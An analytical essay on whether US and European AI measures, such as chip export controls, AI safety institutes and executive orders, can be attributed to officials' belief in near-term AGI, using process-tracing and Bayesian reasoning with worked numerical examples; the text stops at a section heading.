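# Which government measures can be attributed to officials' belief in near-term AGI

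## Background: near-term AGI and the measures in question

Since October 2022, governments have adopted measures aimed at the most advanced artificial intelligence. The United States restricted sales of AI chips to China. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test new models, the European Union and several American states wrote rules for the companies that build such models, and the White House launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to scientific research. Over the same years, some of the officials involved came to expect that AI would soon match or exceed people at most mental work. It is hard to tell how far that expectation explains the measures, because nearly all of them also had more ordinary reasons, such as rivalry with China, fear of cyber-attacks, industrial policy or the wish to regulate a fast-growing industry.

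### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as people across most cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every human player is not AGI, because it can only play chess. A single system would come close if it could draft a contract, debug a company's software and design a chemistry experiment, each about as well as a competent professional.

Definitions of AGI vary. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, sets the threshold at human-level performance on "a wide variety of tasks". Ben Buchanan, who had been President Biden's special adviser on AI, told Klein (2025) in the New York Times podcast *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* that the standard definition is a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. Klein's own wording for the episode was stricter, requiring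 a system that can beat humans at almost any such task. These differences matter when someone predicts when AGI will arrive, since a system could meet the first definition years before it met the last.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, such as a system that could do better research than the best human team in every science at once. Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the phrase already had a technical meaning before President Trump made it the federal government's official name for AI in general in September 2026.

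A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4 was one when OpenAI released it in 2023 but is far from one now. Legal texts can use the phrase more narrowly. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* explains that, under the executive order Trump signed in June 2026, a model counts as a "covered frontier model" if its hacking abilities pass a threshold that officials set by a classified test.

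By late 2026, frontier models included Anthropic's Mythos, which has what Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* calls a notable ability to find and exploit severe software flaws. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, mentions recent cyber breaches in which AI agents played a part. In August 2026, CNAS described AI progress as steady and declined to judge whether or when AGI will come.

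Much of the case for an early date rests on scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how models improve with more computation, more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In the simplest form, a model's error at predicting text, L, falls with training computation C as L = aC⁻ᵇ, where a and b are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. If b is 0.05, ten times the computation lowers the error by about 11 per cent and a hundred times lowers it by about 21 per cent. The gains are small but dependable, and a company can estimate them before it spends the money. However, the formula predicts only error on text, and nobody has a comparable formula for how low that error must be before a model could do a lawyer's job, so anyone who uses these curves to date AGI is adding their own judgement.

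A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a legal duty applies. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or piece of a word. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens of text would then need 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and below the 10²⁶ at which Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report to the government.

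### Why the date matters

Suppose a measure costs c and brings a benefit B only if AGI arrives while the measure still has some effect, say within five years. The measure is worth taking if p × B is larger than c, where p is the probability that AGI arrives in that time. If the benefit would be ten times the cost, p has to exceed one in ten. An official who expects AGI in about three years will put p well above that. An official who expects it in about forty years might put p at 2 per cent and so would not take the measure, even if the two agreed about everything else, including how powerful and dangerous AGI would be and how much it would matter who built it first.

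Windows of this kind are common in technology policy. A ban on selling a component becomes less effective as the other side learns to make its own. Computing equipment becomes outdated within years, and a safety test written for one generation of models may be of little use for the next. The timeline also affects whether a government can wait. A government with forty years ahead of it can let evidence accumulate and legislate after the first serious accidents. Buchanan's favourite example of good safety policy followed that course. American railroads adopted block signalling, air brakes and standard track gauges after many crashes and deaths. He told the story to argue that safety rules help an industry grow, but the railroads also learned from accidents over a long period, and a government expecting AGI in three years would not have that time.

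A CNAS study assumes, without predicting, that AGI is imminent or already exists. It divides the contest between the United States and China into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to achieve it, only one has it, and both have it. Some of its recommendations depend heavily on the early phases being near. It recommends that Washington run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China develops it first. Few officials would spend time on either if they expected AGI in the 2060s. Other recommendations, such as countering the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure, make sense on almost any forecast.

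An official can think AGI is a few years away and still do nothing about a large part of its consequences, if those years run past the next election. Klein pressed Buchanan on what the Biden White House had prepared for workers who might lose their jobs to AI. Buchanan answered that he and his colleagues had consulted economists in 2023 and 2024, but had not expected the problem to arrive within Biden's term and knew that any serious response would need Congress, which was "not in the cards". The work stayed, in his words, more of an intellectual exercise than a policy exercise.

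### The belief inside government

In a March 2025 interview with Klein, Buchanan gave unusually direct testimony that a senior official held this belief. He had been close to the centre of American AI policy, mostly on national security, and had no tie to an AI company. He said he expected extraordinarily capable systems in the next couple of years, "quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency". He disliked the term AGI but thought it would fit them. Klein said he had been hearing much the same from other people in government and in the AI laboratories, who had once guessed five to fifteen years and now said two or three.

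Buchanan almost immediately qualified this. He was not sure that a system able to do almost any human cognitive task would appear in the next four years or so, but he expected "something like that", a system of remarkable breadth that exceeded people in some cases. When Klein suggested systems that could replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, Buchanan narrowed this to key parts of such jobs. *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, an article published the same month in the newsletter Understanding AI, summarised his view as transformative AI probably arriving before the end of the decade, which is less specific about both the technology and the date. In either version, he expected something close to AGI within ten years.

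Buchanan based his forecast mainly on trend lines. He said these looked very clear from the White House, where he had nothing to sell, though many people had dismissed talk of AGI as corporate hype. The officials' forecast was not wholly independent of the industry's, however. Buchanan recalled that the heads of the laboratories seldom lobbied him for particular policies, but told him that the technology was coming much sooner than he thought and that the government should get ready, and asked for help in obtaining electricity.

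Buchanan described his administration as laying a foundation for AGI, which would arrive after it had left office. In his account, export controls on chips would slow China and give the United States a lead, which he hoped it would use for safety and for coordination, possibly with China itself. The AI Safety Institute would bring technical expertise into government before anyone had to decide whether to make testing compulsory. Klein complained that people who forecast the most transformative technology in history become vague when he asks what to do about it. Buchanan replied that one can extrapolate the trends and see AGI coming without having a 14-point plan for 2027. He singled out the chip controls as worth doing early in any case.

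In the same conversation he gave reasons that would hold even if AGI were a century away. Better AI helps a state break into networks and defend its own. The United States also collects more satellite images than its staff can examine, and today's AI is already good enough to help by picking out the important ones.

The interview has limits as evidence. Buchanan was looking back, after more than two years of rapid progress in AI, on decisions that began in October 2022. He said the trend in AI's effects on jobs was clearer in 2025 than it had been in 2023 and 2024. His confidence in 2025 is therefore a weak guide to how confident anyone was when the first chip controls came out. He was also only one adviser in an administration where many other people had a say.

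The next White House did not simply inherit his view either. Advisers to Trump, including David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, doubted that AGI was near. Vice President JD Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit in early 2025 addressed a different dispute. Vance argued that governments had been too risk-averse about AI, an opinion that doesn't depend on when one expects AGI. Klein played the speech to Buchanan, who agreed with a good deal of it, including its emphasis on workers and on American preeminence, but objected to the idea that safety and opportunity conflict.

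The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to the episode in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*. He agreed that AGI will matter a great deal when it comes but thought Klein was far too certain that it was imminent. The AI Now Institute objects on political grounds in *The AGI Mythology*. It argues that the supposed race to AGI lets governments neglect the harm that existing AI does to their citizens, and that both the Biden and Trump administrations have used investment, executive power and regulatory inaction to push American companies ahead.

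### The measures

The measures differ in legal force. Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results, which Buchanan called the closest his administration came to regulation. The American AI Safety Institute relied on voluntary agreements, as does the scheme for early government access in the order of June 2026. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the 2026 order expressly rules out any mandatory licence. The European and state rules are binding on the companies they cover.

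| Date | Measure | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US chip export controls | Restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them |
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order on AI | Required developers of the largest models to share safety-test results; Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| November 2023 | British and American AI Safety Institutes | Test advanced models for dangers such as help with cyber-attacks and biological weapons |
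| August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | Places duties on providers of general-purpose models, from August 2025 |
| October 2024 | US National Security Memorandum on AI | Promotes AI in defence and intelligence, limits some uses and offers AI companies help with security |
| January 2025 | US "diffusion rule" | Extended chip licensing to most of the world; the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025 |
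| January 2025 | Biden's executive order on AI infrastructure | Sought faster power supply and permits for data centres |
| July 2025 | America's AI Action Plan | Sets out the Trump administration's planned federal actions on AI |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents |
| November 2025 | Genesis Mission | Applies AI, federal data and national-laboratory computers to scientific research |
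| December 2025 | Decision on Nvidia's H200 chip | Opens the way to sales of a powerful AI chip to approved customers in China |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Places safety and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, from January 2027 |
| June 2026 | US order on AI innovation and security | Sets up voluntary government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release |
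| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Commits six companies, voluntarily, to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight |
| September 2026 | US order on terminology | Tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" |
| October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | Gives a group of senior US officials 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities |

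## When a policy can be attributed to a belief

A measure can be attributed to officials' belief in near-term AGI only if the officials who decided on it held that belief, the belief influenced their decision, and the measure would have been different without it. A cabinet secretary may expect AGI by 2030 and raise it in every meeting but still sign an order that any successor would have signed for other reasons.

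Political scientists face the same problem whenever they explain a policy by an idea, such as free trade or Keynesian economics. Jacobs (2013), in *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*, asks for evidence that decision makers held particular ideas, that those ideas shaped their choices, and that the ideas did not simply follow from the material circumstances of the choice. The last requirement is narrower than showing that the policy would have been different without the idea, but it helps to establish whether it would have been. If officials began to talk about AGI because they already wanted a tougher policy on China, they would have adopted that policy without the talk of AGI.

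### Objections to each premise

Officials' public statements are weak evidence of their beliefs. Jacobs points out that office-holders have strong reasons to hide self-interested motives and offer public-spirited ones, even in memoirs and interviews years later. Researchers who take such statements at face value will overestimate the influence of ideas. An official who wants a larger budget can say that AGI is coming whether or not he expects it. Officials may also understate their belief in AGI. For much of this period the subject sounded like science fiction to many listeners, so a believer who needed votes or signatures had good reason to talk about cyber-attacks instead.

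It is also unclear how many officials believed AGI was near. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the forecasting group AI Futures, Marsh claims that as of 2025 only a handful of people across all three branches of the US government understood what was going on. He sets a high bar for understanding, and he has a reason to describe the government as unaware because he is arguing for more attention to AGI. Klein, by contrast, had been hearing from people in government that AGI was two or three years away. Both accounts could be right if the believers were few but well placed. Whether a policy can be attributed to their belief would then depend on which decisions they could influence.

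Advisers are easier to interview than the people they advised, but they usually do not make the decision. Buchanan has explained why he favoured the chip controls, but the Commerce Department issued them, and a cabinet secretary can approve a memo for a different reason than the adviser had for writing it. Even when the person who holds the belief also makes the decision, most of the process linking the two takes place in their head. Jacobs regards this as a special difficulty of explaining policy by ideas, because a researcher may establish that someone held a belief without being able to show that they applied it to a particular choice.

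A belief in near-term AGI does not determine which measure an official will support. Marsh reports that people at AI Futures disagree about whether export controls are good or bad, although the group takes near-term AGI very seriously. A bigger American lead could allow more work on safety, but it could also make the US government less willing to make a deal with China. So an official's belief that AGI was near can explain her support for chip controls only if she also thought that keeping chips from China would help.

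The counterfactual is the hardest premise to defend, because several causes may each have been enough. In a standard philosophical example, two fires meet and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. If rivalry with China and the expectation of AGI would each have produced chip controls alone, neither is a but-for cause of the controls' existence. Such overlaps are common in politics. Jacobs explains that voters, legislators and presidents choose agents who share their goals, so an official's convictions and incentives tend to favor the same policies. A president determined to outcompete China will probably appoint people who think AI will decide the contest.

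### What a belief can change

Officials' belief in near-term AGI can change the timing, form or scale of a measure that the government would have adopted anyway. For example, a government's rivalry with a neighbour might have led it to restrict chip sales in 2026, through a list of military customers in that country. If its officials come to expect AGI within five years, they might instead act in 2023, restrict every chip above a certain computing speed, and require licences for sales to forty countries. Only the date, design and reach of these controls should be attributed to the belief, because the rivalry would have led to some chip controls anyway.

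Evidence about one of these effects may not apply to the others. To show that belief changed the date, one would look for a reason officials refused to wait, such as a warning that the controls would soon lose their value. Design can be more revealing. Marsh wants the US to prepare equipment that would let data centres run approved models but not train new ones, so that the US and China could each check that the other was keeping to an agreement to slow AI development. He would start soon because China is building up its own chip industry and the number of chips to track keeps growing. Such equipment has little use in ordinary industrial policy, so a government that paid for it would reveal something about its expectations. Scale is usually harder to interpret, because budgets grow for many reasons.

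Attributing a measure to a belief is interesting only if the belief changed what the measure does, such as which companies it covers, because almost any belief held by the person drafting an order will have changed a sentence somewhere.

### Rival explanations

A measure adopted as a hedge is easily mistaken for evidence that officials believe AGI is near. If a measure would be worth ten times its cost should AGI arrive within ten years, an official who puts the chance of that at only 15 per cent should still adopt it, as should one who puts it at 70 per cent. Its adoption therefore does not show which estimate an official holds. A measure that would be worth only one and a half times its cost is better evidence, because it is worthwhile only if the chance exceeds two-thirds. Expensive measures with little other use are the best evidence of belief, provided that the officials weighed the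 costs at all.

In Washington, it is respectable to support planning for AGI as a hedge, without expecting it soon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a meeting of about 80 people at the US Capitol in September 2025, including two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. The participants disagreed about when AGI might come, and some thought that no single estimate could support a policy, but they broadly agreed that the uncertainty strengthened the case for planning early. The expert report that preceded California's SB 53 contains a similar argument. Counting everyone who reasons this way as a believer in near-term AGI would make the belief seem far more common than it is.

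Some measures respond to what AI has already been shown to do, not to a forecast. The June 2026 order on early access to frontier models came after Mythos had demonstrated that it could find and exploit severe software flaws. One useful check is whether the measure would still be worth having if AI progress stopped tomorrow. Testing a model that can already break into networks clearly would be. The check can mislead when officials treat today's capability mainly as a sign of what will come next year, because the demonstration then led to the measure by changing their forecast.

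A government can compete with China over AI without expecting AGI, because AI already helps armies, spies and manufacturers. Several speakers at the Capitol meeting thought that AGI motivated parts of the American technology sector more than it motivated Beijing, whose "AI Plus" strategy concentrates on putting AI into existing industries. Participants also described the American government as supporting competitiveness for economic reasons rather than explicitly racing China to AGI. If they were right, rivalry alone could explain many government measures. A government motivated by rivalry would be expected to restrict many strategic technologies, including ones with no bearing on AGI, whereas a government that expected AGI would pay special attention to the computing power needed to train the largest models. Both motives would lead to much the same policy on advanced chips.

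Industrial policy explains some measures much better than others. A government that wants to help its own companies has an obvious reason to speed up permits for data centres, but much less reason to stop its chipmakers from selling to a huge foreign market.

Lobbying can be hard to separate from belief as a cause of policy, because it can work by changing what officials believe. If an AI company persuades an official that AGI is three years away, and he then finds the company more electricity, the lobbying caused the policy through the belief, and both are causes. If he would have found the electricity anyway to please the company, the policy can't be attributed to the belief. Jacobs suggests looking at whether people stick to a professed idea on issues where they gain nothing from it. In this example, that would mean checking whether the official also backs safety rules that the company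 opposes. The Biden White House gives a mixed result on this kind of test, since it prepared little for the job losses that its own forecasts implied. Buchanan's explanation is that Congress would not act, which accounts for the inaction without assuming that officials doubted AGI was near.

Public alarm after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is another possible explanation, particularly for the measures of 2023. A government facing worried voters has reason to announce something visible whether or not its officials expect AGI.

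These explanations can be true together, so it is a mistake to ask only whether belief or "something else" was responsible. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, recommend naming specific alternative explanations and, where motives mix, specifying the mixtures. For chip controls, the possible motives could range from almost entirely belief in near-term AGI, through an equal mix of that belief and rivalry, to almost entirely rivalry. Fairfield and Charman concede that words like "mostly" then need a more exact meaning than researchers usually give them.

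### No-regrets measures

People who work on AI policy often recommend "no-regrets" measures. The Federation of American Scientists uses the phrase for steps that improve preparedness "without requiring confident predictions about AI timelines or outcomes". Its proposals include government capacity to test models independently, war games, channels through which AI companies can report incidents, and a coordination centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. Such measures are timeline-robust, meaning that the case for them should hold even if AGI is far away.

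One can check whether a measure is timeline-robust by assuming AGI will arrive in the 2060s and seeing how much of the argument for the measure still holds. The case for independent testing holds up well, because governments already use AI systems whose failures they need to understand. The case for war games about AI escaping human control is weaker. Participants at the Capitol meeting valued exercises because they would give officials experience before a crisis, but if the crisis is forty years away, most of those officials will have retired. A war game about AI-assisted hacking, however, would be useful now. So whether a measure is timeline-robust can depend on how the government carries it out.

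When a government adopts a no-regrets measure, we learn little about what its officials expect, since both sceptics and believers in near-term AGI have reason to support it. Belief may still be the cause. An official who expects AGI in three years may promote a testing institute because her sceptical colleagues can accept it. If nobody else would have promoted it, the institute exists because of her belief, even though it can be justified without that belief. Officials may also adopt a measure that makes sense only if AGI is near without believing that it is, for example because a company asked for it.

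### Tests for one explanation against another

When political scientists have few independent cases, they look for causes by process tracing, a close examination of the evidence within a single case to judge between explanations of it. Comparing many governments to see whether belief and policy go together is less suitable here, because there are fewer than twenty measures and many have the same country and officials behind them. Yee (1996), in *The causal effects of ideas on policies*, also warns that relying on statistical associations hampers this kind of research when it tries to establish causes. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts process-tracing evidence into four tests.

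| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | It gains a little support; rivals lose a little | It loses a little support |
| Hoop | It stays in contention; rivals lose some support | It is out |
| Smoking-gun | It has strong confirmation; rivals lose a lot of support | It loses some support but survives |
| Doubly decisive | It is confirmed and its rivals are out | It is out, and rivals gain a lot of support |

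If a minister gives a speech about AGI a month after signing an AI order, the speech is weak evidence (a "straw in the wind") that belief in near-term AGI motivated the order, because politicians who only want to sound modern also give such speeches. Several weak clues can still add up if they all support the same conclusion.

The date of the October 2022 chip controls provides a hoop test. For a belief in near-term AGI to have caused the controls, someone with influence over them must have held it by that month, and Buchanan's confidence in 2025 does not establish that anyone did. The date also rules out public alarm about ChatGPT as a cause of the original controls, because nobody outside OpenAI's circle could use ChatGPT until the following month. Jacobs adds that an idea should have a source older than the decision and a route by which it reached the people who decided. Finding the route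 proves little, however. He cites Alastair Iain Johnston's 1996 study of Chinese arms-control policy. Johnston found that many Chinese officials had spent time at Western security institutes before the policy softened, but he concluded that the ideas they met there had not caused the change.

A smoking gun would be, for example, a note written before a decision in which the responsible minister extends a rule from one country to forty and gives as her reason that she expects AGI by 2028. Such a note would be very strong evidence that the belief influenced the policy. Its absence would be much weaker evidence that the belief had no influence, since ministers seldom write such notes and governments classify many of those they do write.

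A doubly decisive test is rarer still. Suppose a minister has a narrow draft and a broad draft of the same order, and commits in advance to signing the broad one only if her forecasters put AGI within ten years. They do, she signs it, and nothing else changes that week. Had she signed the broad draft after a forecast of forty years, nobody could attribute its breadth to a belief that AGI was near. Governments do not make decisions this way, and Collier notes that researchers usually have to combine weaker tests. He illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which two suspects fail hoop tests and several smaller clues then point to the racehorse as the killer. This method works less well for a policy than for a murder with few suspects, because the list of possible causes may be incomplete and several of them may have acted together.

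The same clue can also count as more than one kind of test. In the story, the dead man's surgical knife confirms that he planned to injure the horse if having such a knife is exceptionally odd, but only hints at it if having one is merely unusual. Similarly, a compute threshold set above every existing model shows that officials were thinking about future models. This is a straw in the wind for a reader who assumes that regulators normally leave room for growth, but stronger evidence for one who thinks they normally regulate existing products.

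Comparing officials within a government can separate causes that usually occur together. Jacobs describes how, in the Soviet and Russian armed forces, veterans of the failed war in Afghanistan were among the fiercest uniformed opponents of the later war in Chechnya. The military's interest in more resources and a wider role does not explain the veterans' opposition, but their experience does. A similar test for AI would compare officials in the same department, with the same budget at stake, who disagreed about when AGI would come, to see whether they also disagreed about the measure.

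It also helps to look for a time when officials' belief changed but the rivalry with China did not. The 2025 change of administration comes fairly close, since advisers who doubted that AGI was near replaced advisers who expected it, while the competition continued. But the two administrations differed in so many other ways that a change in policy between them is only suggestive evidence.

### A worked case

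Fairfield and Charman would drop the four categories altogether, because evidence supports an explanation to a greater or lesser degree and does not come in types. They prefer to estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be if a given explanation were true, and how likely if a rival were true. The ratio of those two probabilities tells us how far to change our minds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the belief mattered ÷ probability if it did not)

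Officials' belief in near-term AGI mattered to a hypothetical licensing scheme for large data centres if, without that belief, the scheme would have been different in some important respect. We start with a 50 per cent probability that the belief mattered.

The text of the scheme cites AGI. Suppose the probability of such a citation was 0.8 if belief in near-term AGI influenced the scheme and 0.4 if it did not, since officials sometimes mention AGI for effect. Starting from even odds that the belief had an influence, the odds become 1 × 0.8/0.4, or 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent.

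Then an insider who worked on the scheme tells a journalist that AGI had nothing to do with it. Fairfield and Charman advise treating such a statement as evidence that the person said it, without assuming that it is true. An insider might deny a real influence to avoid looking credulous, or because she missed the meeting where it came up, so we put the chance of a denial at 0.2 if the belief mattered and perhaps 0.7 if it did not. The odds fall to 2 × 0.2/0.7, or about 0.57 to 1, and the probability to about 36 per cent. Considering the denial before the text gives the same answer.

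Multiplying the ratios in this way assumes that, once we know whether the belief mattered, the passage about AGI doesn't make a denial any more or less likely. That could easily be false. If officials put the passage in for show, they may also have told staff to stick to the story, which would make a denial less likely even though it would be true. If the probability of a denial when the belief didn't matter is 0.3 rather than 0.7, the final odds are 2 × 0.2/0.3, or 1.33 to 1. The probability that the belief mattered is then 57 per cent instead of 36 per cent, which reverses the verdict.

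The starting estimate also matters. With the original numbers, someone who began at 20 per cent would finish at 12.5 per cent, and someone who began at 80 would finish at about 70. The two clues are too weak to bring their estimates close together. Fairfield and Charman measure the strength of evidence in decibels, by taking ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. The text adds 3 decibels in favour of the belief, and the denial takes away about 5.4. They suggest treating evidence as decisive at about 30 decibels, when it is a thousand times more likely under one explanation than under the other.

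The figure of 0.4 averages over different explanations in which the belief did not matter. Suppose one-third of the probability that it did not matter belongs to a hedge, where the text would cite AGI as often as under real belief (0.8), and two-thirds to plain rivalry with China, where it would rarely do so (0.2). Before anyone reads the text, the probabilities are 50 per cent for belief, 17 for a hedge and 33 for rivalry. If the text cites AGI, they become 67, 22 and 11. The citation makes rivalry much less likely, but belief remains three times as likely as a hedge. No number of documents that merely mention AGI would change that ratio if hedgers mention it as often as believers.

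Words can lose even this limited value as evidence when officials are required to use them. A federal agency that follows the September 2026 order on terminology will write "Super Intelligence" whatever its officials expect, so the ratio is close to 1 and the phrase is almost no evidence of their beliefs.

All these probabilities are guesses, and Fairfield and Charman warn that such numbers involve a good deal of arbitrariness in qualitative research. They can still help two people who disagree about the data-centre scheme find out whether they differ over the starting odds or over how often insiders give false denials. They could then investigate the second question.

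### What internal records would add

Internal records could provide much stronger evidence than speeches and interviews. Jacobs points to Yuen Foong Khong's 1992 study of American decisions on Vietnam, which used minutes and correspondence to show that officials repeatedly reasoned from Munich and the Korean War in private. For AI, the equivalent records would be options papers, successive drafts and officials' comments on them. These could show whether anyone raised AGI before the decision, and whether a draft changed after they did.

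Records also show when an alternative was dropped and who was involved. Jacobs's example is the British pension scheme of 1925. Ministers first proposed to build up a fund to pay for it, but a committee of civil servants rejected the fund because they thought politicians would spend it. Jacobs found no sign that anyone in office considered it again. Electoral motives explain this poorly, since ministers had proposed the less popular option and unelected officials had rejected it. If a committee of people who expected AGI soon rejected a narrower version of an AI measure, that would be good evidence that their belief affected the decision. Their belief could not explain the decision if the narrower version was dropped before any of them saw it, unless whoever dropped it was anticipating their objections.

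Silence in the records is harder to interpret. When Jacobs studied the German pension scheme of 1889, he gave weight to the fact that officials never discussed the risk of a later government raiding the fund. He could do so because he had fairly complete transcripts from several bodies, and because some participants would have gained by raising the point. Few recent AI decisions are likely to have such complete records, at least for some time, because much of the material concerns national security. Officials also choose what to write down and what to release, and they argue tactically in private as well as in public. People seldom state what everyone present takes for granted, so a team that unanimously expected AGI soon might have left less evidence of that belief than a divided team.

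## US chip export controls, 2022 to January 2025

The evidence on the chip controls comes mostly from the published rules, officials' later interviews and press reports. The Biden administration issued the first controls in October 2022, closed a gap in them a year later, and extended licensing to the whole world in January 2025. These rounds differed so much in cost and reach that officials may have had different reasons for each.

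### What the rules restricted

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, set out the first round of restrictions. Companies now needed a licence to sell China chips above a certain performance level, computers containing such chips, or many other goods for a Chinese supercomputer, and BIS would normally refuse. The rule also covered equipment for making advanced chips, and Americans needed a licence to help Chinese factories produce them. Some products made abroad needed an American licence too, such as chips made in Taiwan with certain American technology or software for a Chinese buyer. BIS expected the chip restrictions to bring in about 1,600 more licence applications a year.

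BIS justified these controls on military and human-rights grounds. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its own citizens. It described AI as one of the tools for these purposes and noted China's declared aim of leading the world in AI by 2030.

The 2022 rule tested how fast a chip computes and how fast it exchanges data with other chips (its interconnect bandwidth). A company could comply by slowing the connections without slowing the processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that some chips outside the controls could train AI models nearly as well as those inside, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the interconnect test with one based on performance density.

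Total processing performance (TPP) is roughly a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 4,800, the level at which controls apply. Dividing TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres gives its performance density. If this chip measures 800 square millimetres, its density is 6. A Chinese company that could not buy it might instead connect three smaller chips, each with a third of the performance and area. Each small chip has a TPP of only 1,600, but its density is still 6, so the new density threshold covers it. In its summary of the changes, the Bureau of Industry and Security described this threshold as a way to pre-empt future workarounds.

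| TPP of a data-centre chip | Performance density | What a seller to China needed from late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A licence, which BIS would normally refuse |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | A licence, which BIS would normally refuse |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which had 25 days to object |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which had 25 days to object |

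These controls did not cover chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800 if they were not designed or marketed for data centres. The 2023 rule also extended licensing requirements to more countries, because Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad.

The diffusion rule of January 2025 went much further. *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, describes it as a worldwide licensing requirement for advanced chips. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lists the exceptions for certain allies, which could buy chips without a licence, and for small orders, which could go almost anywhere. Most other countries received an allocation, and BIS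 would normally approve sales until it was used up and refuse them afterwards. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, still faced refusal whatever the quantity.

Large cloud companies could obtain a single authorisation to build data centres around the world, but it limited where they could put their chips. An American company with a million controlled chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and at least 750,000 in the United States and certain allied countries combined. It could have put no more than 70,000 in any one country outside that group.

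BIS also controlled the export of model weights for the first time. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are needed to run a copy of it. The control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, except those whose weights anyone could download and closed models weaker than the best downloadable model. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*), and by then the Trump administration had announced that it would rescind the rule.

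### The AGI argument for the controls

The AGI argument for export controls has four premises: AI becomes more capable with more computation, AGI is near, the first country to reach it gains a lasting advantage, and export controls can hold China back. Someone who accepts all four will think that delaying China by a few years could permanently decide the contest, and will accept large commercial losses to cause that delay.

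The claim that AI capability grows with computation was the best supported of these in 2022. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan said he became convinced of it between 2018 and 2020. He considered the 2020 paper on scaling laws by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic the strongest technical evidence. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May of that year, then showed that heavy spending on computation improved capability. He thought the pattern had held since then.

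AI progress also depends on methods. If better methods let a Chinese laboratory match last year's best model with a tenth of the chips, a control that leaves it with a tenth of the chips will only delay it. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* re-examines the assumptions behind the diffusion rule partly because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released competitive models at low cost. This objection is limited, because an American laboratory can use the same methods with all of its chips. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) makes a broader objection, that scaling seemed to have hit a wall. That looks hard to defend given the models that followed later that year, such as Mythos.

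The claim that AGI was near had much less support in 2022, because scaling laws don't predict when it will arrive. RAND's later *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes national-security circles as seeing a sprint to AGI that one country will win in the next few years. The paper disagrees and expects something closer to a marathon, in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies. Its description doesn't establish how common the sprint view was when BIS wrote the first controls.

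An advantage lasts only if the leader advances faster than rivals can copy it. This could happen if the first AGI speeds up AI research so much that a rival six months behind never catches up. But a rival might steal the model or make better use of a weaker one. Buchanan is wary of relying on a technical lead. He pointed out that the British and French invented the tank, but the Germans worked out how to conquer Europe with it. He said that a lead in computing power gives a country time, and that a country that wastes the time gets "zero points". The diffusion rule set security conditions for storing the most advanced models, which suggests officials thought a lead could be stolen.

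Whether controls can hold China back is still in dispute. CNAS (2025) expected the gap between American and Chinese AI to widen as the controls took effect, if current technical trends held. But the controls have had many gaps. China bought chips just below the 2022 thresholds, and according to Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, its imports of chipmaking equipment doubled after the controls began. Buchanan would have liked a near-total ban on that equipment and earlier limits on high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need. According to Brookings, the Chinese company Zhipu built its GLM-5 model entirely on domestic chips. This proves that the controls did not stop China, though they may still have slowed it; nobody can observe what Zhipu would have built with unlimited American chips.

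The military argument for the controls depends on much weaker assumptions than the AGI argument. An official can accept it even if she expects AGI in 2070 or never. She only has to think that computing power improves weapons, intelligence gathering and code-breaking, and that the controls would leave China with less computing power.

### What officials and others say about the motives

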